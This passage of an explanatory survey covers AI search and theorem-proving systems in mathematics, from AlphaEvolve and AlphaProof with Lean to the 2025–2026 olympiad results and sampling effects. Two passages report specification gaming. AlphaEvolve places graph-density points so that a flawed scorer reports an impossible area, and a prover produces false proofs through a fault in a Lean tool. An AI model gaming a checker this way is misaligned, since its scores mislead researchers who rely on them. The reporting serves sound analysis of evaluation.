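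Another loophole appeared in a problem about triangles in graphs. For each density of edges, the mathematicians wanted to know the lowest possible density of triangles. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 examples, each giving one point on a chart. The scoring program joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. But a straight line between two valid points can pass through combinations of densities that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the area under the true curve as possible, and its area came out smaller than the proven minimum.

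The mathematicians replaced the straight lines with bounds they could prove from each point, and AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct curve. They spotted the mistake quickly because they already knew the correct answer. On an open problem, an invalid score like this could look like a discovery until someone checked the construction independently.

The study's estimate that a problem took up to a few hours to prepare leaves out the practice that made the mathematicians better at prompting. They expect a traditional approach without prior knowledge to take significantly longer, but they did not time one for comparison.

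A noisy score can lead a search to the wrong choice even when the score has no loophole. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by using ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and an older system called ADAS to design scaffolds for answering questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Each scaffold could call the small model GPT-4.1-nano up to ten times per question. Each method chose between scaffolds by testing them three times on the 30 questions from 2024, and the final test used the questions from 2025.

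All the scaffolds that the searches selected did worse in the final test than majority voting, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. The scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the two sets of questions, while the accuracy of majority voting fell by only about five. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which may explain why both fell.

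Choosing a scaffold that scored well by luck could explain the rest. The researchers estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to 0.5 points would take more than 60 tests of each question, which implies a standard deviation of at least 2.2 points with three tests. If 50 scaffolds were equally good, the highest measured score among them would then be about five points too high on average. When the researchers retested promising scaffolds from independent sampling more thoroughly before choosing one, they found a better scaffold, about as good as majority voting with ten answers, without changing how the candidates were produced.

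### Changing what the model has to write

People can also reformulate the task by changing what they ask the model to write. In AlphaEvolve, the model usually writes a program that runs the whole search for a solution. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) instead asks the model for three smaller functions. One creates a starting arrangement, another improves any arrangement it receives, and the third disturbs an arrangement by a chosen amount.

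A program written by people combines these functions. It improves several starting arrangements and keeps the best. It then repeatedly disturbs and improves that arrangement, making large disturbances at first and smaller ones later, and keeps the result only if it is no worse. This is a version of basin-hopping, an optimization method from 1997. The change therefore affects the scaffolding as well as the problem setup.

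They tested the idea by packing 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The best earlier human result was a side length of 3.9434, and AlphaEvolve had reached 3.9301. GigaEvo, an open-source system that asks for a complete program, reached 3.9296. With the same evolutionary settings and time limit, ImprovEvolve reached 3.9245. The reformulation gained less here (0.0051) than GigaEvo had gained over the human record (0.0138), the reverse of what happened with the uncertainty inequality.

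Conventional optimization software came very close without a language model. In work that Kravatskiy and colleagues cite, researchers expressed the packing problem as a system of equations and constraints, and commercial solvers reached 3.9249. This suggests that formulating the problem well can produce most of the improvement in this case. The language model may still have helped with generality. The program that ImprovEvolve evolved for 11 hexagons also set records for 12, 15 and 16 without further evolution, whereas GigaEvo's best program produced overlapping hexagons when run on 12.

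On the second autocorrelation inequality, ImprovEvolve reached 0.9512 without help, better than GigaEvo's 0.9478 but below AlphaEvolve's 0.96102. ImprovEvolve set a new record of 0.96258 only after an expert edited the program so that it could start from AlphaEvolve's solution. That record depended on AlphaEvolve's earlier search, the new program and the expert's changes, and we can't divide the credit among them by comparing final scores.

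### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To measure how much a search algorithm contributes, researchers need to keep the following the same for every method:

- the language models, including how often each one is used
- the instructions, hints and starting program
- the search space and scoring code
- the budget, the number of runs and the effort spent on tuning
- the rule for choosing the final answer, including how often it retests noisy candidates

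A budget is harder to equalize than it looks, because it can be a sum of money, a number of tested programs or a time limit, and the choice may favour one method. The two baselines took one to three hours per problem because they can test many programs in parallel, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten hours. A comparison based on time would favour the baselines more than one based on cost. Gideoni and colleagues also compared the methods by the number of programs tested, and the baselines did only slightly worse than in the comparison by cost.

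Using the same prompt for every method can also bias the comparison, as the circle-packing results show. Researchers could test every method with every prompt to see how the methods respond to the same advice. Or they could give each team the same amount of time to write its own prompt, to see how well each method works when its users know it well.

Measuring the effect of a formulation requires changing only the formulation and keeping the search algorithm the same, as with the uncertainty inequality. For the kissing problem, the missing comparison is a test of how close the baselines get to 593 with AlphaEvolve's budget, starting program and expert advice.

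## AlphaProof and the role of the formal proof checker

FunSearch needs scores for partial success, which are hard to assign to an unfinished proof. AlphaProof, the system that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, gets round this by estimating how many steps a proof still needs, which it learned to do from proofs that Lean had accepted. Because Lean helped train the model as well as check its answers, the credit is harder to divide than in FunSearch or AlphaEvolve.

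### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

People usually write a Lean proof as a series of tactics, which are commands that update the proof state. The proof state lists the facts available so far and the goals that remain. If the goal is "P and Q", for example, one tactic splits it into the goals P and Q, and later tactics must prove both. Lean runs each tactic and either rejects it as invalid or returns the new state.

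AlphaProof's central model is a network with 3 billion parameters. It reads the proof state, proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The search repeats this cycle:

1. It starts from the original statement and follows the most promising tactics until it reaches a state that it has not yet explored.
2. The network proposes six tactics for that state. Lean runs them, and the search discards the invalid ones.
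3. The network estimates how many steps remain from that state, and the search uses the estimate to update its view of every tactic on the path.

If a tactic splits a goal into parts, the search needs a proof of each part and gives priority to the one that looks hardest. In other states s, it chooses the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1).

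Q is higher when fewer steps seem to remain. N counts earlier visits, so the second term favours tactics that the search has tried less often, and c(s) sets how much weight that term gets. π is the probability that the network gave to the tactic. Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200, which almost cancels the effect of π. A tactic with a probability of 0.5 gets only about 3% more weight than one with a probability of 0.001. The network therefore influences the search mainly through the tactics it proposes and its estimates of the remaining steps.

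Some tactics are small automatic provers. AlphaProof's proof of an inequality from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad has two steps. The first applies a standard theorem about averages from Mathlib, Lean's main library. The second calls nlinarith, a tactic that looks for a way to combine known inequalities, and gives it a few facts about cubes as hints. The network chose the theorem and the hints, and software that people had written did the rest of the algebra. Hubert and colleagues report no run without such tactics, so we don't know how much AlphaProof depends on them.

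### Training on 80 million problems

The team first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text, then trained it to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. The next stage required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so the team trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. From about a million problems, it produced around 80 million Lean statements, including several versions of each problem.

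Many of the translations were probably wrong. Just before the 2024 olympiad, the translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems on the first attempt. But a wrong translation is still a mathematical statement, and AlphaProof could learn from trying to prove or disprove it.

In the main training stage, the system picked a statement and decided at random whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it. AlphaProof searched until it succeeded or used up its budget. If Lean accepted the result, the steps in it were added to the training data, and the network learned to predict both the successful tactic and the number of steps remaining. The network learned nothing directly from failed attempts. This stage took about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day). Translating the problems took another 100,000, while imitating Mathlib had taken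 only about 10.

Hubert and colleagues compared versions of the network from different points in this stage, using the same search and the same checker. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 search cycles. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search, so extra search during a run did not make up for the training they lacked.

Learning from proof attempts can also help a prover without a language model. In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues trained an older type of prover this way. It solved over 40% more problems than a baseline prover allowed the same number of inferences.

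### Practising on variants of the problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the problem, which Hubert and colleagues call *test-time reinforcement learning*. A Gemini model writes variants of the problem in Lean, such as simpler cases, generalizations and lemmas that might help. The most promising variants become starting points for more, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network then trains on the variants and the original problem, learning from every proof or disproof that Lean accepts.

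The table shows how results improved with the average amount of computing per problem. The olympiad set contains 258 past problems, excluding pure geometry. The other set contains 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Method and computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
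| Practice on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At its lowest compute setting, AlphaProof solved more than half as many olympiad problems as it did at its highest, which used 360,000 times as much compute. Much of its strength was therefore already in the network, with at most a little help from search and Lean.

It is less clear how much the practice itself adds, because the table has no result for search alone at the same budget. Increasing the search budget 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours, raised the score by 10.5 points on the olympiad set and 11.5 on the Putnam set. If the scores kept rising at the same rate with each doubling of the budget, search would reach about 56% and 53% at 500 TPU days, not far below the results with practice. That is a long extrapolation, and search may well level off sooner. Hubert and colleagues say that practice often solves problems that more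 search cannot, but these figures alone are not enough to establish that.

Going from the least to the most computing raised the success rate from 38.6% to 75.7% in number theory, but only from 11.2% to 20.3% in combinatorics. The automatic translator also did worst in combinatorics, translating 33.3% of the sample correctly, compared with 81.3% in algebra. Poorly translated training problems may therefore explain part of the gap, but combinatorics may also be harder to do in Lean.

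The developers kept Lean proofs of the test problems out of the training data and removed training problems that were too similar to them. They acknowledge that the general training text may still have included ordinary-language solutions to past olympiad problems, so a new competition is a cleaner test.

### The 2024 olympiad

The team stopped training and fixed all the settings before the 2024 olympiad problems came out. AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6, which were in algebra and number theory. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved problem 4, the geometry problem. Neither system solved problem 3 or problem 5, which were in combinatorics. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the result that July, but its researchers did not publish the full method until November 2025.

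The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers judged AlphaProof's solutions by the official rules and gave them full marks. The two systems together scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest of the year.

AlphaProof took two to three days for each problem it solved. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each, or an average of an hour and a half per problem. AlphaProof therefore took roughly 30 to 50 times as long, and this comparison doesn't account for how many chips it used.

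People translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Problem 5 was so awkward to translate that the experts failed on the first day. The judges had advised that solving the formal problem mattered more than translating it, and human contestants also receive the problems in their own language. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof solved. Translation by hand was therefore probably not essential to the score, although someone would still have had to check the automatic translations.

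Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions with this property". For each of these, a second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code and had examples written by people, generated 500 guesses, and the correct answer was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each guess. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6, the hardest. The proof of problem 6 therefore started from an answer that Gemini had supplied and that the quick check had hardly helped to identify.

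### Where the checker ends and the model begins

In their textbook *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, Chen and Jiang (2026) present the usual division of labour, in which AI explores and conjectures while Lean verifies. This is a fair summary of a single run, except that Lean also computes the new proof state after each tactic. Without this feedback, a prover has to track the state itself, as Kripner and Straka (2026) explain in *NanoProof*.

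The division no longer holds once we include training. At the end of a run, Lean can accept or reject AlphaProof's proof but cannot change the network that produced it. During training, Lean's verdicts also determine what the network learns. Without Lean in the final check, the same network would produce the same proofs, with less assurance that they are correct. Without Lean in the main training stage, the developers would have had no verified proofs to train on and would have been left with a network that imitates Mathlib. An experiment that removes Lean only during a run therefore does not measure what it contributed to training.

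Lean also helped train the translator. The team had AlphaProof try to prove that a new translation was equivalent to one written by an expert. When it succeeded, the team added the translation to the training set, which grew from about 7,000 examples to about 70,000.

Some of what the network learned therefore came from the checker, as Kambhampati's description of a "compiled" signal suggests. But a verdict is useful only if there is a good candidate to accept, so the network and the search, which had to find each proof before Lean could approve it, also share credit for the skill. Their early attempts relied on what the network had learned from human proofs.

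An automatic checker can also mark millions of attempts, which no group of mathematicians could do. *Lemmata's AlphaProof and the IMO*, an outside assessment written before the 2025 olympiad, therefore suggested that the verifier might make AlphaProof easier to scale, though it described creative solutions as still out of reach.

Lean can provide more detailed feedback than AlphaProof uses. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trained provers on individual steps as well as on complete proofs. If Lean accepts a proof, every step gets a reward of 1. If Lean rejects it, the steps before the first error get one reward, and the first error and everything after it get a different one. This lets a prover learn from the valid part of a failed proof.

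With 64 attempts per problem, the method raised one prover's score on miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-competition problems, from 56.7% to 59.2%. On ProofNet, which has undergraduate problems, the score fell from 19.1% to 19.0%. One likely reason the gains were modest is that a valid step may not help complete the proof, and Lean's checks don't show which valid steps do.

### The comparison with human correction

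People also become good at mathematics by having teachers correct their work, and the skill is still theirs. This is a good answer to anyone who denies that the network has any ability because a checker trained it. It doesn't settle the causal question, since the teachers still made a difference.

In one respect, the network deserves more credit than a student with a good teacher. A good teacher explains what went wrong and suggests a better approach, whereas in AlphaProof's main training stage Lean only ran the tactics and confirmed which proofs were complete. People supplied the network's examples of good mathematical style through Mathlib, but the network had to find most of its training proofs by search.

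The comparison works less well for the olympiad result, because AlphaProof trained for two to three days on variants of the exam question while Lean checked every attempt. A contestant with that kind of help would be disqualified. A research mathematician is a closer match, because she can spend months on special cases before returning to the full problem. Hubert and colleagues say this approach, which the mathematician George Pólya described, inspired their method. But she has to check most of her special cases herself, whereas Lean does the checking for AlphaProof.

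We can't test AlphaProof's independent skill by having it write proofs without a checker and marking them afterwards, because its network needs a new proof state from Lean after every step. We can measure only what the network adds to Lean.

### What Lean certifies

Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check, confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. Before AlphaProof's developers count a proof, they run standard Lean on a file containing the full statement and proof, and check that the proof relies on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. If the proof passes and the kernel is sound, the formal statement follows from those axioms.

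The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. For example, suppose a theorem is about every number that is greater than 2 and less than 1. There are no such numbers, so Lean will accept a proof that they are all prime. Hubert and colleagues found and corrected statements in the original miniF2F benchmark that were false or had contradictory assumptions. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* that even after Lean accepts a proof, people need to check whether the main statement and its supporting definitions capture the intended mathematics.

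The software between the prover and the kernel can also fail. Kripner and Straka found that their prover had produced 12 false proofs by exploiting a fault in a common tool for running Lean one step at a time. The tool did not have the kernel check everything each tactic produced. When the researchers ran one of these proofs in standard Lean, Lean rejected it. A fault like this is especially harmful during training, because a network that learns from false proofs will produce more of them.

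The fact that a proof passes Lean's check also doesn't show whether the theorem is new or important, or whether anyone can follow the proof. Some of the proofs Hubert and colleagues published, for example, use "and" as the name of a variable. A proof file doesn't reliably show whether AlphaProof found the proof in two minutes, found it after three days of practice, or copied it from a person.

### Formal provers in 2026

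AlphaProof no longer stands out as it did in 2024. The table lists miniF2F scores reported by Hubert and colleagues and by Kripner and Straka.

| System | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | Small network trained from scratch, with AlphaProof's style of search | 50.8% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 | Fine-tuned language model with step-by-step search | 86.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Language model that writes whole proofs | 88.1% |
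| BFS-Prover-V2 with a planner | The same, with Gemini 2.5 Pro planning the proof | 95.1% |
| AlphaProof, 2 TPU minutes | Specialized network with search | 96.3% |
| AlphaProof, 500 TPU days | The same, with practice on variants | 99.6% |
| Seed-Prover | Language model that makes heavy use of Lean's feedback | 99.6% |

The benchmark versions and budgets differ, so small gaps in scores mean little, and the best systems already score close to the maximum. On harder problems, Ju and colleagues report that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, while AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. Harmonic released those problems and proofs in Lean so others can recheck them, and *Aristotle* (2025) cites the release.

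NanoProof is the most useful system here for dividing the credit, because it follows AlphaProof's search closely and its developers used the same corrected benchmark. Its network has about a billion parameters, and its reinforcement learning took 45 hours on four accelerators. By the developers' estimate, AlphaProof used more than 10,000 times as much computing in total. With a similar search and the same kind of checker, NanoProof scored 50.8% and AlphaProof at least 96.3%. Most of that gap must come from the network, its training problems and the computing behind them, but we can't separate their effects because all three changed together. NanoProof also beat HyperTree Proof Search, an earlier system of similar design, with about a ninetieth of the computing, so the amount of computing doesn't explain everything.

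Specialized provers now often work alongside general models. Adding Gemini as a planner raised BFS-Prover-V2's score by nine points, although it also increased the amount of computation. Aristotle combines a specialized search model with reasoning in ordinary language. Even AlphaProof relied on Gemini to translate problems, guess answers and generate problem variants.

Ju and colleagues gave the leading role to a general model instead of a specialized prover. Their agent Rethlas, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, proposed a proof in ordinary language for a question in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014, and a second copy of the model reviewed the proof. Another agent, Archon, then translated it into Lean and filled gaps in the argument, with essentially no human help. Rethlas found the main argument before Lean had checked any of it. But Rethlas had a search engine covering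 about 13.6 million mathematical statements, which found a result by the mathematician Jensen that was crucial to the proof. Part of the credit for replacing the specialized prover therefore belongs to the search engine and the published literature.

These results show that a general model with access to Lean can do work that once seemed to need a specialized prover, but not that it does so more efficiently. Kripner and Straka leave open whether small search-based provers can compete with large general models given equal compute. The answer may depend on how much of the general model's training we count. They estimate that training the general model underneath the original BFS-Prover took about a thousand times as much compute as the whole NanoProof project. Leaving that training out understates the compute behind the general model's proofs, but counting all of it overstates the compute,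 because the same model can also do many other tasks.

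## Olympiad gold medals and the effect of drawing many samples

In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver-medal score, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English. Neither company used a formal proof checker, but a system without one can still write many proofs and submit only the best. Its score then depends on how many proofs it wrote and on who or what chose among them.

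### What OpenAI and Google disclosed in 2025

Both systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, scoring 35 out of 42 points. As Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes, that was exactly the threshold for gold, so one lost point would have meant silver.

OpenAI gave its experimental model the official problem statements and two sessions of four and a half hours, as in the contest. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, which reproduces the company's announcement, adds that three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score. The model gave no solution to Problem 6. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, Noam Brown shared no technical details of the extra computing the model used while it answered. OpenAI published the proofs but didn't state in its announcement how many drafts the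 model wrote.

Google said more about its method. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, write that Gemini used "parallel thinking", which explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before giving an answer, but they don't say how many. The team also trained this version of Gemini on extra theorem-proving data, gave it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. Luong and Lockhart don't make clear whether Gemini could consult the collection during the contest or only learned from it beforehand.

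The IMO's coordinators marked Google's proofs by the criteria they use for students. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, argued in a post quoted by Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025) that nobody can claim a medal without the organisers' unpublished marking guideline. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his objection matters for a score exactly on the threshold, where one lost point would mean losing the gold. Still, the marking is the easier part to check, because anyone can read OpenAI's proofs.

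### How the test conditions affect the score

The time limit is a poor measure of how much work a system did. A thousand copies of a model running side by side for four and a half hours do 4,500 hours of work. In best-of-n sampling, a system generates n answers and submits the one it ranks highest. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl compares this to several students working separately and handing in only their best solution. Human scores would probably rise too if the rules allowed this.

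Riehl also cites Terence Tao's point that what an AI can do depends on how people test it. In his posts at the time, Tao imagined a team leader who gives the students several days per problem, lets them work together, submits only their best solution, and quietly withdraws the team if no solution is good enough. Students who would miss a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold under these conditions.

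The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisers "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing was used, whether humans were involved and whether the results can be reproduced. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge that Google's certificate likewise covers the submitted answers but not the system that produced them.

The choice of problems also mattered. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated five of the 2025 problems easy to medium and the sixth "brutal". Only one other olympiad since 2000 had so few hard problems. Epoch AI concludes that the gold medals showed better reliability on problems of a familiar difficulty rather than a new capability. A medal is also an odd measure of AI ability. Its threshold depends only on how the human contestants score, as Epoch AI's *What will the IMO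 tell us about AI math capabilities* points out, and different problems are hard for AI systems.

### MathArena's test with 32 attempts

Outsiders couldn't rerun the two companies' unreleased models, but they could test public ones on the same problems. MathArena, a project that evaluates models on new competitions, had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the most promising one itself. People then marked the chosen solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5, which came out after the contest, 38.1%. Even GPT-5's score is 16 points out of 42, less than half of what OpenAI and Google each reported.

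So drawing many samples does not by itself turn an ordinary model into a gold medallist, at least not with 32 samples and this way of choosing. But a best-of-n score combines two abilities. If each answer is correct with probability p, and the model picks a correct answer with probability s whenever there is one, then for independent answers

probability of submitting a correct answer = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] · s.

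With n = 32, a model with p = 0.05 and s = 0.4 succeeds about 32% of the time, as does a model with p = 0.012 that always chooses correctly. A better verifier would help the first model a lot but not the second. MathArena's scores can't distinguish them, because the markers saw only the chosen solutions.

### A pipeline in which the model corrects itself

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used the same three public models and reported five solved problems out of six with each. Their pipeline works as follows:

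1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigour ahead of reaching an answer, and tell it to present partial results if it can't find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
3. In a separate call, the model acts as a strict marker. It goes through the solution step by step and lists the faults without repairing them. It labels each one as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the claim may be true but the reasoning is incomplete.
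4. As an option, another check removes complaints that are themselves mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution in response to the list, or explains itself better where it disagrees. The new version goes back to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the check five times. It rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

Huang and Yang repeat the whole procedure, if necessary, until it produces a solution that passes. They report an accuracy of about 85.7%, which would be 36 points, one more than five perfect solutions earn.

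Their explanation for the gain starts with the fact that Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in one call, which is too few for a typical olympiad problem. The model almost always used them all in step 1. Each of 32 separate attempts runs into the same limit, but a second call that starts from the first draft can get further. Some of the pipeline's contribution is therefore to work around this limit, and a model that can reason for longer would need less of this help.

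The pipeline and the 32 samples did not have equal budgets, so GPT-5's rise from 38.1% to 85.7% does not quite isolate the pipeline's contribution, although Huang and Yang say it does. Any olympiad solutions in GPT-5's training data might also have helped the pipeline more, because a model that can partly reproduce a proof may be unusually good at correcting a draft of it. Huang and Yang argue that such solutions would help both methods equally. MathArena ran a better test, using the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 contestants. The model alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd.

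The pipeline's success is fairly strong evidence that the mathematics was already within the models' reach. The models had no web search, code, other tools or outside corrections, and the instructions for writing and marking proofs contain no mathematics specific to a problem. Huang and Yang describe the models' ability as latent and the pipeline as essential for turning it into rigorous proofs. But if having an ability means succeeding reliably when one tries, the model had it only inside the pipeline, not in a single call.

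### Does training add ability or only reliability?

Coverage, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, is one way to measure latent ability. *Large Language Monkeys* popularized the idea in 2024. On a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250 attempts per bug. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Software tests identified the successful fixes.

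Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used coverage to study what reinforcement learning adds to a model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they compared base models with versions trained on problems that have checkable answers. The trained versions were much better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and that it can narrow the range of problems the model can solve.

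An invented benchmark of 100 problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model has a 2% chance per attempt on 80 of the problems and no chance on the other 20. Training raises the chance to 90% on 60 problems but reduces it to zero on the rest. With one attempt, the base model solves 1.6 problems on average and the trained model solves 54. With 256 attempts, the base model solves about 79.5 and the trained model 60. The curves cross at about 69 attempts.

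One objection is that a model given many tries can reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, a common test in this research, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of hitting the answer within 1,000 tries. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' reasoning on hard problems and found valid arguments, so guessing doesn't explain all the correct answers. But Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a sample as correct only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another model. They found that, on this measure, the trained model kept its lead on the AIME even at large k.

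Another reply is that earlier training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some tasks on which the base model failed in every attempt. Those failures don't prove that the base model had no chance of success, but a chance that small hardly matters in practice. More recent work still finds cases where training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@256, so the dispute now seems to be about which kinds of training widen the range of problems a model can solve and which narrow it.

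Even on the sceptical reading, the model deserves a good deal of credit for its olympiad results. Raising the chance of finding a proof from one in 100 to one in two is a large practical gain, and it came from training, whose effects are part of the model. Sceptics dispute whether the gold medals show that the model can now solve kinds of problem that earlier models could not.

### The perfect scores of 2026

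At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, seven of 666 contestants got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced that their systems also had. Both results are self-reported, although the companies say that the IMO's official process produced the marks.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the students had finished. According to Xiaohongshu, the rules banned people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing between the system's solutions. That closes one of Tao's loopholes, but a program can still choose between them. Neither company had published its computing resources or number of attempts in enough detail for an independent comparison.

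Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits the model with the score. According to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026), the studio that built the model says it put a version of it in an internal harness that generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The promised technical report had not appeared by 17 August 2026, so we can't tell how much the harness contributed to the score.

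Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported perfect scores for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul reports that agents based on Anthropic's Claude, not the organisers, marked those answers. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) also reports full marks for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a workflow where models solve problems, then review and revise the solutions. These results may well be right, but they are weaker evidence than official marks because model graders sometimes accept proofs that official graders reject, as happened with NVIDIA's entry in the same olympiad.

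### NVIDIA's count of its attempts

Official IMO graders gave NVIDIA's system 30 points, one above the gold threshold. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that the system used no tools, internet access or formal prover. It used three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model: the general release, a version fine-tuned on proofs and assessments of proofs (the SFT version), and a version trained further by reinforcement learning (the RL version).

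For each problem, the three versions first wrote a total of 384 proofs, using eight prompts that suggested different strategies. The two specialized versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. If none passed, the models received up to 16 of the best proofs with criticisms attached and wrote 192 revisions. This could continue for up to eight rounds. Finally, all three versions marked the remaining candidates, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average over 48 judgements.

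The contest run generated 2.31 billion tokens and used about 4,785 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 530 GPUs running for the full nine hours of the contest. Problem 1 took 5.6 million tokens to prove, while Problem 2 took 227 million. The proofs of Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 got full marks, and Problems 3 and 6 earned one point each.

More time brought only a modest improvement. The team let the search continue after the deadline, and after nearly eight and a half hours it had a better proof for Problem 6. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave the proof four points out of seven. The search's result on Problem 3 did not improve. The weaker models in *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) also failed on Problem 3 in all 18 runs across two agent harnesses, so the scaffolding could not make up for what those models lacked.

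Moshkov and colleagues also tested how much extra samples improve the score on 30 other olympiad-level problems, with a maximum of 210 points. Each row below shows the score when the system submitted its top-ranked proof from the first round. A jury of three outside models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, graded the proofs.

| First-round attempts per problem | Tokens (billions) | Score |
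|---|---|---|
| 128 from the RL version | 0.76 | 135 |
| 256 from the RL version | 1.59 | 139 |
| 128 from the RL version, 64 from the SFT version | 1.55 | 159 |
| 128 from the RL version, 128 from the general release | 1.06 | 140 |
| 128 from each of the three | 2.67 | 158 |

Doubling the attempts from one model added four points, while using almost the same number of tokens on a differently trained model added 24. With 128 attempts each, the verifier accepted the SFT version's proofs of five problems for which it had accepted none from the RL version. Doubling the RL version's attempts produced an accepted proof for only one of those five. One model may have almost no chance of solving such a problem even though the other has a reasonable chance.

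On the dispute over coverage, these results show no sign that reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems the model can solve. Adding 128 attempts from the general release, the model from which both specialists derive, produced no accepted proof for any problem that the RL version had missed. However, the general release had already been through a lot of training, so it is not a base model in Yue and colleagues' sense. The problem set is also biased against the general release, because the team deliberately included ten problems that the general release had failed to solve.

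Revising proofs helped more than drawing fresh samples. When the RL version worked alone, the number of problems with an accepted proof rose from 7 after the first 128 attempts to 12 after 128 revisions, and to 23 after eight rounds. In the sampling test, a second batch of 128 fresh attempts raised the number only from 13 to 14. The two experiments used different rules for accepting proofs, so the starting points aren't comparable, but the large difference between the gains supports Huang and Yang's view that the models can often repair a proof they couldn't write correctly the first time.

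### Checking one's own work

NVIDIA's system had no outside verifier, so its success depended on how well the models could judge proofs. Moshkov and colleagues measured this on 300 proofs from their experiments, using the outside jury's marks as the standard. The general release accepted 31.6% of the incorrect proofs even when all eight of its judgements had to agree. The panel used in the contest accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones.

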